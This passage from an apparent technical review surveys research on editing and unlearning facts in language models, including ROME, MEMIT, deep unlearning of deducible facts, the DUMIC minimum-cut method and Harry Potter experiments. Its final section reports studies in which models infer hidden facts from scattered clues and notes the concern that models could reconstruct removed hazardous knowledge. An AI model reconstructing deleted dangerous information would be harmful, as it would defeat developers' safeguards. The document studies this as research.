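| Two-step questions that go on from the new object | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Two-step questions that lead to the edited subject | 37.7% | 39.1% |

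The first row fits the prediction that editing one fact about a subject damages other facts about it. More than 60% of the answers about the same subject that should not have changed did change. The second row fits the prediction that an edit doesn't spread to the facts that logically follow from it, although some of the questions in that row are about the edited subject itself.

Cohen and colleagues also looked at 200 wrong answers after ROME edits to LLaMA, an early version of the Llama models. The model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of them. In 45% it declined to answer or gave a response like "unknown", and in 34.5% it produced a wrong object or unrelated text. All of these are failures when inserting a fact, but a deletion succeeds if the model outputs "unknown" for a fact that would have revealed the target. This is some evidence against the prediction, because an edit seems to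 disturb related facts even where it does not update them correctly. But the sample includes tests where the old answer was right and so could not appear among the errors, so old answers probably make up more than 20.5% of the wrong answers about implied facts.

Edits carried over well to other names for the same subject. In every setting, accuracy was at least 86.8% on questions that used an alias, such as "Prince Roger Nelson" for Prince. This may be because the earlier layers identify the person, which gives a later layer very similar keys for both names, but not for two different people such as Camila and Wyatt.

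*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains. For example, Andrew Stanton created the film WALL-E and works for Pixar, which has its headquarters in Emeryville. If an edit makes James Watt the creator, the model should give a different answer when asked where the creator's employer has its headquarters. Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of such questions correctly. After ROME edits, it recalled 88.3% of the new facts but gave the right new answer to only 7.4% of the chained questions. After MEMIT edits, the figures were 96.2% and 7.0%. Prompting the model to reason step by step raised the score on chained questions to 19.9% for ROME and 11.8% for MEMIT.

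These chains run in the opposite direction from the one that matters most for the family tree. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* distinguishes following an edit forward to its consequences from tracing a target back to the facts that support it. MQuAKE tests the forward direction, which in the family tree would mean deleting the fact about Camila's child and then asking who Wyatt's maternal grandparents are. Deep unlearning concerns the backward direction, specifically whether editing a conclusion weakens the facts that support it. Neither MQuAKE nor RippleEdits was built to measure that, so the argument from separate keys is still partly a prediction.

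### Too much spread or too little?

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared editing directly with unlearning in *KnowledgeSmith* and concluded that the effects of editing tend to spread too far, while those of unlearning tend not to spread far enough. They used AlphaEdit for editing and ReLearn for unlearning. ReLearn trained the model towards a new answer, so both methods replaced facts. They tested 13 models on four-choice questions about subjects such as the discovery of the DNA double helix, at three levels from broad concepts to specific details.

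The paper's main result is hard to trust because of how it measures spread. For editing, it uses 1 minus the accuracy on related multi-step questions as a proxy for spreading too far. For unlearning, it uses that accuracy itself as a proxy for not spreading far enough. The plotted values are about 18% to 28% for editing and 72% to 82% for unlearning, so accuracy on the related questions was about 72% to 82% in both cases. The two methods may therefore have affected those questions in much the same way, and the contrast may come from the definitions.

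The test scores are also weak. After 1,000 training examples on specific details, the edited Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) scored between 4% and 25% across the four subjects, no better than guessing. The scores are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that each is based on only 24 questions. The introduction and the results section contradict each other on whether broad concepts or specific details suffer more from excess spread.

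A separate analysis by Luo and colleagues is more convincing. They had GPT-4o sort the failures in open-ended answers, and it found that changes spread too far in 35% of cases after editing and 15% after unlearning. In their example, editing the date of DNA's discovery also changed the date for RNA. They also report that direct answers changed while answers to reversed questions stayed stable, which matches Xu and colleagues' results.

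A closed-form edit can easily spread to unrelated facts with similar keys while missing logically connected facts with different keys. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) similarly attributes unwanted spread mainly to correlations in a model's internal space. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) tests whether the similarity between two facts' gradients indicates how well an edit to one will carry over to the other. In a family tree, the facts that imply the target are about relatives with their own names, so an edit will often spread to the wrong facts.

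### Does a deducible fact count as remembered?

Deep unlearning arguably demands too much, because it sometimes requires more than true forgetting does. We wouldn't normally say that someone remembers a fact just because they could work it out. As with Ines Talvorn's record, a model that had never seen the fact might still infer it, in this case from the marriage and who Wyatt's father is.

The extra deletions also affect other people. Wyatt and Xavier may not mind the model knowing that Xavier is Wyatt's father. The inference can also be wrong, because Xavier could have had Wyatt with someone else. The rule works in the synthetic data if the invented families include no stepchildren, but many inferences from real encyclopedias and novels are only probable.

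The strength of this objection depends on who makes the deduction. Wu and colleagues check the facts one at a time and then apply the rules outside the model, so a failure shows that someone who extracted the retained facts could deduce the target, not that the model would ever state it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) takes a similar approach to connected facts in general, with a second, more powerful language model as the adversary. If a public register already lists the marriage and Wyatt's father, an adversary can deduce the target without the model, so deleting those facts from the weights protects nobody.

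But a model can also do the deduction itself. A user who asks "Who is Wyatt Ross's mother?" gets the same answer whether the model recalls it or infers it. Wu and colleagues' method doesn't test for this, but other results suggest that models can combine facts that are in their context. Step-by-step prompting nearly tripled ROME's score on MQuAKE. When Xu and colleagues put the edited fact in the prompt, Llama 3 answered 51.78% of the reversed questions correctly, compared with 0.88% after AlphaEdit. Reasoning models routinely add facts to their own context by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. *REDaCT* (2026) therefore defines unlearning for these models as stopping them from revealing or indirectly reconstructing the deleted information in their reasoning as well as in their answers.

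An edit at Camila's key would do little to stop the model from naming her. The model can write "Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross" using Wyatt's key, then write "Xavier's wife is" and use Xavier's key to continue with "Camila Flores". It uses Camila's key, where the refusal is stored, only after it has written the answer.

A reasonable rule is to treat a deducible fact as remembered if the model arrives at it when asked an ordinary question and allowed to reason. This is consistent with the EDPB's test, which depends on what people could obtain by reasonable means. A developer would first delete the target fact, then ask the model about it from several directions with reasoning switched on. If the model never arrives at the answer, there is little reason to also delete the fact of who Wyatt's father is. If it does, the developer has to weigh the harm of disclosing the target fact against the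 harm of deleting facts about other people.

The mother fact doesn't need this weighing, because "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross" and "Wyatt Ross's mother is Camila Flores" contain almost the same information, and anyone who wants the first deleted would want the second deleted too. But they are separate triples with different subjects and keys, so a closed-form method given only one will probably leave the other intact. Any deletion request for a family relationship should therefore include both directions.

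## Deleting facts that can be inferred from an encyclopedia or a novel

The invented family network came with a complete list of facts and 48 exact rules, so a program could check whether the remaining facts implied the deleted one. Real knowledge has no such list or rules. Suppose a developer deletes from a model the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If the model still answers that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, anyone can infer the deleted fact. The inference isn't certain, since meteorites also leave craters, but few people would doubt it.

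*Do LLMs Really Forget?* proposes a looser test than exact deduction for whether a deleted fact can be inferred. In one of its examples, a model that no longer names a company's chief executive may still know that a certain person oversees the company's operations, attends its board meetings and signs its executive decisions. Each of these facts is a weak clue, but together they leave little doubt that this person is the chief executive.

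### Facts with a measure of uncertainty

The researchers treat a model's knowledge as a graph in which triples link entities such as people and places. Each triple has a fourth entry, u, for how unsure the model is of it. To measure u, the researchers ask the model whether the triple is correct and offer the options "Yes", "No" and "Unknown". From the probabilities p of the three options, they compute the entropy

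u = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy u is 0 when one option has all the probability and about 1.58 when the three options share it equally. If "Yes" has 90% and the others 5% each, u is 0.57. A triple counts as retained if "Yes" is the most likely option and u is at most 1. This criterion is lenient, because "Yes" can meet it with a probability of only 50%.

A model's raw probabilities can be a poor measure of its knowledge. Llama 3's confidence differed from its accuracy by 47.5 percentage points on average. Rescaling the probabilities reduced the gap to 3.1 points.

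Under the paper's definition, a deletion succeeds if a judge who sees the retained facts gives the target an inference score no higher than a chosen limit. Success therefore comes in degrees and depends on the judge. A stronger reasoner may infer more from the same facts, so a deletion could pass this test now and fail it later without any change to the model.

### Probing the model

Nobody can ask a model about every possible triple, so the researchers use an existing database to decide which triples to ask about. They mention Wikidata as a possible guide, but their experiments used YAGO3-10, which draws on Wikipedia, Wikidata and the dictionary WordNet. YAGO3-10 contains over a million triples, covering 123,182 entities and 37 relations.

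The search starts at the target's subject. The researchers take the entities within three links of it in the database and ask the model about each relation that might connect them to the subject. Entities that the model connects with enough confidence become starting points for the next round. Finally, the researchers keep only the facts that lie on a chain of at most three steps from the target's subject to its object, which they call the supporting subgraph. They use the database only to choose the questions, so the subgraph can include false statements that the model accepts. It can also miss facts that the model knows but the database doesn't cover.

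The judge is o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The researchers give it the subgraph with the entropies, tell it to treat those facts as true and use nothing else, and ask for a score from 0 (no inference possible) to 5 (near certainty). A score of 3 or more means the target reasonably follows.

To check the judge, three PhD students scored 50 targets under the same instructions, after the researchers had hidden some of the facts at random to vary the difficulty. The paper describes the correlation between the students' scores and the judge's as strong, but gives no coefficient in its text. In one disagreement, the subgraph for the target (Gmina Cybinka, located in, Słubice County) had 47 triples, including the target itself. The judge scored it 5, but the human rater overlooked that triple and scored it 0.

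In another case the judge missed a chain that a human found. The target fact was that Mooresville, North Carolina, is in Iredell County. The human inferred it from three "facts" the model retained, that Mooresville is in Mecklenburg County, that Mecklenburg County is in the town of Pineville, and that Pineville is in Iredell County. All three are false; Pineville is a town in Mecklenburg County. The human's score of 4 followed the instructions, but it's hard to see how an attacker could use such a chain.

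### How much ordinary tests overstate forgetting

The researchers chose 200 targets for each of two models and tried to remove them with five gradient-based methods. They trained all the weights or only LoRA's added matrices, and wrote the targets as sentences or as questions, which gave 40 settings.

Their score is the average relative fall in the judge's rating. A target that the judge rated 5 before the deletion and 2 afterwards scores 0.6. For comparison, they calculated the same score after giving the judge only the target triple and its entropy, which is close to an ordinary unlearning test. When the judge also had the supporting facts, the score was at least 20% lower in 33 of the 40 settings, and more than 30% lower in 27.

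Some of those percentages are calculated from very small numbers, such as a fall from 0.027 to 0.007 for a method that had hardly removed anything. For each model and format, the table therefore shows the highest-scoring method among those that left at least 80% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts unchanged.

| Model | Targets written as | Method | Score, target alone | Score, with supporting facts |
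|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | Sentences | SCRUB, LoRA | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | Questions | NPO, LoRA | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | Sentences | NegGrad+, all weights | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | Questions | Gradient ascent, LoRA | 0.47 | 0.29 |

In these four settings, the ordinary test overstated forgetting by 0.11 to 0.19. Some other settings scored above 0.9 even with the supporting facts included, but only by damaging the model's knowledge of neighbouring facts. Scores rose when facts needed higher confidence to enter the subgraph, so facts the model was unsure of also contributed to the leaks.

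Some of these leaks come from a near-duplicate of the target fact, and others from inference. One target was that Alexander Morten played for Wanderers F.C., and the judge recovered it from the retained triple (Alexander Morten, works at, Wanderers F.C.), which is almost the same fact under another relation. Another target, that Bridgewater Township lies in Somerset County, New Jersey, had to be inferred from the retained facts that it borders Bernardsville and that Bernardsville is in the county. The paper doesn't separate these two kinds of leak, though they call for different remedies. A developer can list the rewordings of a fact in advance but has to search for the other facts it could be inferred from.

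In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) use separate questions that reword a deleted fact, replace its subject, reverse its relation, or ask about something one reasoning step away. They also found that answers could reappear in a model's middle layers after unlearning. They tested many unlearning methods but note that locate-and-edit methods, such as ROME and MEMIT, work only on data in triple form.

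### Searching without a database

Testing whether a target fact can still be inferred is easier than preventing the inference. *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, a September 2026 preprint that shares several authors with the YAGO study, presents Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts (DUMIC), a method for choosing which other facts to delete.

DUMIC searches for supporting paths without a database. It prompts the model for facts about the target's subject, collects the entities in the reply, and prompts the model again for how each one relates to the subject. It repeats this for each new entity until a path reaches the target's object or becomes too long. Because a reply covers only some of the facts stored in the model, DUMIC also uses the Jacobian lens, which translates vectors from the model's middle layers into words. These words can suggest entities missing from the reply.

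A path from subject to object may not support the target fact. For example, two wizards may have visited the same shop without being related. DUMIC therefore uses a second, stronger model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to check whether the facts on each path jointly support the target, and discards the paths that fail. It then removes facts that the model under test can't confirm in a multiple-choice question.

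The team tested this with Qwen3.5 (27 billion parameters) and Gemma 4 (31 billion) on the seven Harry Potter novels, which were probably in both models' pretraining data. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted triples from each chapter, with one reviewing the other's output, and the team merged names such as Lily Evans and Lily Potter. This produced a reference graph with 1,862 entities and 4,122 triples. DUMIC's search didn't use the graph, so the team could compare the search results with it. For each model, the team targeted the 100 facts the model had learned that had the most supporting paths in the graph.

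| Model | Paths found from replies only | Paths found with the lens | Paths in the reference graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 2,218 | 2,618 | 3,197 |
| Gemma 4 | 828 | 1,376 | 2,794 |

These figures count only the paths that survived the checks. With the lens, DUMIC found at least one path for 96% of the targets on Qwen and 93% on Gemma. But on Gemma it found only half as many paths as the reference graph contains, and a deletion based on the search can easily leave the paths it missed intact.

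### A minimum cut by hand

Deleting every supporting fact would break all the paths DUMIC found, but it would also remove far more than necessary. DUMIC instead looks for the set of facts that includes at least one from every path and in which the model has the lowest total confidence. This assumes that the facts the model is most confident in are most worth keeping.

Suppose the target is that Ron Weasley is Ginny's brother. The search has found these four supporting facts, with invented confidences.

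| Fact | Cost |
|---|---|
| (Ron, son of, Arthur) | 0.9 |
| (Arthur, father of, Ginny) | 0.5 |
| (Arthur, husband of, Molly) | 0.8 |
| (Molly, mother of, Ginny) | 0.6 |

One path goes from Ron to Arthur to Ginny, and the other from Ron to Arthur to Molly to Ginny. Taking the lowest-weight fact from each path would mean deleting that Arthur is Ginny's father and that Molly is her mother, for a total weight of 1.1. Deleting that Arthur is Ginny's father and that he is married to Molly would total 1.3. Both paths begin with the fact that Ron is Arthur's son, so deleting that fact alone, with a weight of 0.9, breaks both.

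No set of facts with a lower total weight would disconnect Ron from Ginny. This can be shown by treating each fact as a pipe whose capacity equals its weight. Water can flow from Ron to Ginny at a rate of 0.5 through Arthur alone and 0.4 through Arthur and then Molly, which fills the pipe from Ron to Arthur. Any set of facts that stops this flow must have a total capacity of at least 0.9. The largest flow through a network always equals the capacity of its smallest cut, so a computer can find the cut quickly by computing the flow, even in a large graph.

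DUMIC adds the cut to the target and passes both to an ordinary unlearning method. Across the 100 Qwen targets, the supporting subgraphs added 516 facts to the forget set, while the cuts added only 136, because many paths pass through the same few facts.

However, the model's confidence in a fact is a crude measure of how much deleting it matters. In the example, the lowest-weight cut removes the fact the model is surest of, and most readers would miss the fact about Ron's father more than the one about Molly's marriage. A developer could use other weights, such as how often people ask about each fact, without changing the algorithm.

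### Results on the Harry Potter books

The DUMIC team measures forgetting by scoring the supporting paths in the reference graph. A path scores 1 if the model gets any of its facts wrong after the deletion. Otherwise, the score is the relative fall in confidence in the path's weakest fact. The average over all paths and targets is called the Unlearning Effectiveness Score, like the score in the YAGO study, but the two aren't comparable. The team also samples 30 other facts near each target and counts how many of the model's answers about them stay the same.

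The table shows the results for NPO with an added training loss on facts to keep.

| Model | What was deleted | Facts in forget set | Forgetting score | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Targets only | 100 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Qwen3.5 | Targets and all supporting facts | 616 | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5 | Targets and minimum cut | 236 | 0.883 | 0.891 |
| Gemma 4 | Targets only | 100 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
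| Gemma 4 | Targets and all supporting facts | 639 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Gemma 4 | Targets and minimum cut | 232 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

On Qwen, deleting only the minimum cut achieves most of the forgetting with a small part of the damage caused by deleting all the supporting facts. On Gemma, deleting all the supporting facts changed four out of five neighbouring answers, and the near-perfect forgetting score partly reflects that damage. Since a wrong answer counts as a broken path, a ruined model scores very well. After plain gradient ascent on all the supporting facts, Gemma scored a perfect 1.000 on forgetting but kept none of its neighbouring answers and solved no reasoning problems.

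The minimum cut scored higher than deleting only the targets in all ten combinations of model and method. On Qwen, it also lowered agreement on neighbouring facts every time, by 6 to 14 percentage points. Part of the gain came from training on more examples. When the team enlarged the targets-only forget set to 236 examples, the score with the same version of NPO rose from 0.555 to 0.716, about half the way to DUMIC's 0.883.

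Four of the five methods scored about 0.8 on Qwen without deliberately altering the supporting facts. Gradient-based training on 100 facts about the same characters evidently spreads to other facts about them. After LoRA training on the targets alone, this spread disappeared and sometimes reversed. Three of the five methods had negative scores, meaning Qwen had become more confident in the supporting facts overall.

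Harry Potter may be an unusually hard case. Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *The Silence of the Facts*, found that larger models have more trouble forgetting popular entities and often lose related knowledge too, while rare facts are much easier to remove without side effects. An obscure person's record might therefore suffer less damage than Ron Weasley's. But the facts in a novel also appear in reviews and encyclopedias that nobody asked to delete. *DUSK* (2026) tested nine unlearning methods on this problem and found that they struggled to separate information found only in the unwanted documents from information that other documents share. DUMIC cannot make that distinction, because a minimum cut considers a fact's weight but not its source.

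### More targets, less forgetting

On Qwen, the forgetting score averaged over the five methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. The drop was much larger for some methods than for others. The score for SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, fell from 0.996 to 0.485, while the score for gradient ascent fell from 0.992 to 0.841.

The larger target sets also included less connected facts, because the team ranked the targets by how many supporting paths they had. The researchers suggest that the search may have covered those facts less well, leaving more paths uncut. Sampling targets at random for each set size would separate the effect of set size from the effect of connectedness.

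Even so, the result is discouraging for deletion at the scale of the Wikipedia experiment, where the forget set for GPT2-XL had 26,896 facts. At 2.36 facts per target, as on Qwen, that set would grow to about 63,000. At an average of 80 seconds per target, the search alone would take 25 days on the team's hardware. These figures could be much lower, because targets can share supporting facts, searches can run in parallel, and an obscure Wikipedia fact probably has fewer supporting paths than Harry Potter's friendships. But each additional fact would need its own edit, and both LAW and MEMIT failed to delete a larger share of facts as the forget set grew.

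### Giving the chosen facts to a closed-form editor

Neither the YAGO study nor the DUMIC paper ran a closed-form method. The format would allow it because a minimum cut consists of triples. A developer could give MEMIT the 236 triples for Qwen as one batch.

The shared key would cause more trouble. Facts with many supporting paths are likely to be about central characters, so many of the 236 triples probably have the same few subjects. Each refusal would also block other facts about the character it covers.

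The costs that DUMIC assigns also don't fit this kind of edit. In the example, Ron is the subject of both the target and the first fact on each path, because every path that DUMIC follows starts at the target's subject. One refusal at Ron's key could therefore delete the target and break every path at its first step, without searching for a cut. The deletion would look almost perfect by DUMIC's own measure.

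The question "Who are Arthur Weasley's children?" uses Arthur's key, and the model could still answer with a list that includes both Ron and Ginny, which would reveal that they are siblings. DUMIC's paths run from Ron to Ginny, so they leave out the triple (Arthur, father of, Ron), which runs towards Ron. Gradient-based training may weaken this triple along with its reverse, but closed-form edits have mostly failed to carry over to reversed relations.

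A version of DUMIC for closed-form editors would need two changes. It would also delete the reverse of each fact in the cut, and it would count damage per subject instead of per fact. Editing Arthur would count as losing everything worth keeping about him, so deleting more facts about him would add no further loss. In the example, deleting the target and its reverse already requires edits to Ron and Ginny. Breaking the link between Ron and Arthur in both directions would add only Arthur, while cutting Ginny off from both parents would add Arthur and Molly. The first option still does less damage, but it now counts as losing three characters' records to delete one fact about two of them.

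Some clues are general knowledge, and these are even less suitable for an editor to delete. The Mount Fuji inference depends on (volcanic activity, forms, craters), a well-formed triple whose subject might appear in any geology question. It is better to delete the fact that Mount Fuji has a crater at its summit, because that fact has the mountain as its subject and so shares a key with the target.

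### Clues without a path

Some deleted facts could be recoverable even though no short chain of triples leads to them. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 to predict the distances between known cities and a hidden city with a made-up name, such as "City 50337" for Paris. No training example identified the hidden city, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away from it. After training on about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities, the model named the right city 56% of the time on average, without any of the examples in its prompt and without writing out its reasoning.

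GPT-3.5 essentially failed the task when given up to 200 of the same examples in its prompt, without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers conclude that the model probably worked out the city during training, rather than recalling the distances and combining them when asked.

Deleting the facts that support the inference would be impractical here. Three exact distances are normally enough to fix a point on the globe, so if a model had learned the distances from Paris, labelled only "City 50337", to 100 other cities, a developer would have to delete 98 of them to leave its location ambiguous. Even that might fail, because the model may already have stored the conclusion (City 50337, is, Paris). An editor can accept that triple as input, but no extraction program would find it, since no document contains it.

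In another experiment, the researchers trained models on the results of single coin flips and tested whether they had learned how biased each coin was. It takes at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time with 90% confidence. From the probabilities that the trained models gave to the two values, the researchers could tell which coin a model had seen for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 versions of GPT-4. Each flip could be written as a triple, but none of those triples would state the coin's bias, and deleting any one of them would make almost no difference.

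The team was concerned that after developers remove hazardous documents from training data, a model might reconstruct the missing facts from what remains. They thought the models of the time were unlikely to do this in dangerous subjects, which would require much more complex inferences. They also built their training sets for the experiments, whereas real clues are mixed in with a great deal of irrelevant text. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted, and both are now several generations old. To check whether a model has inferred such a fact, a developer can't rely on searching the training documents and has to question the model directly.
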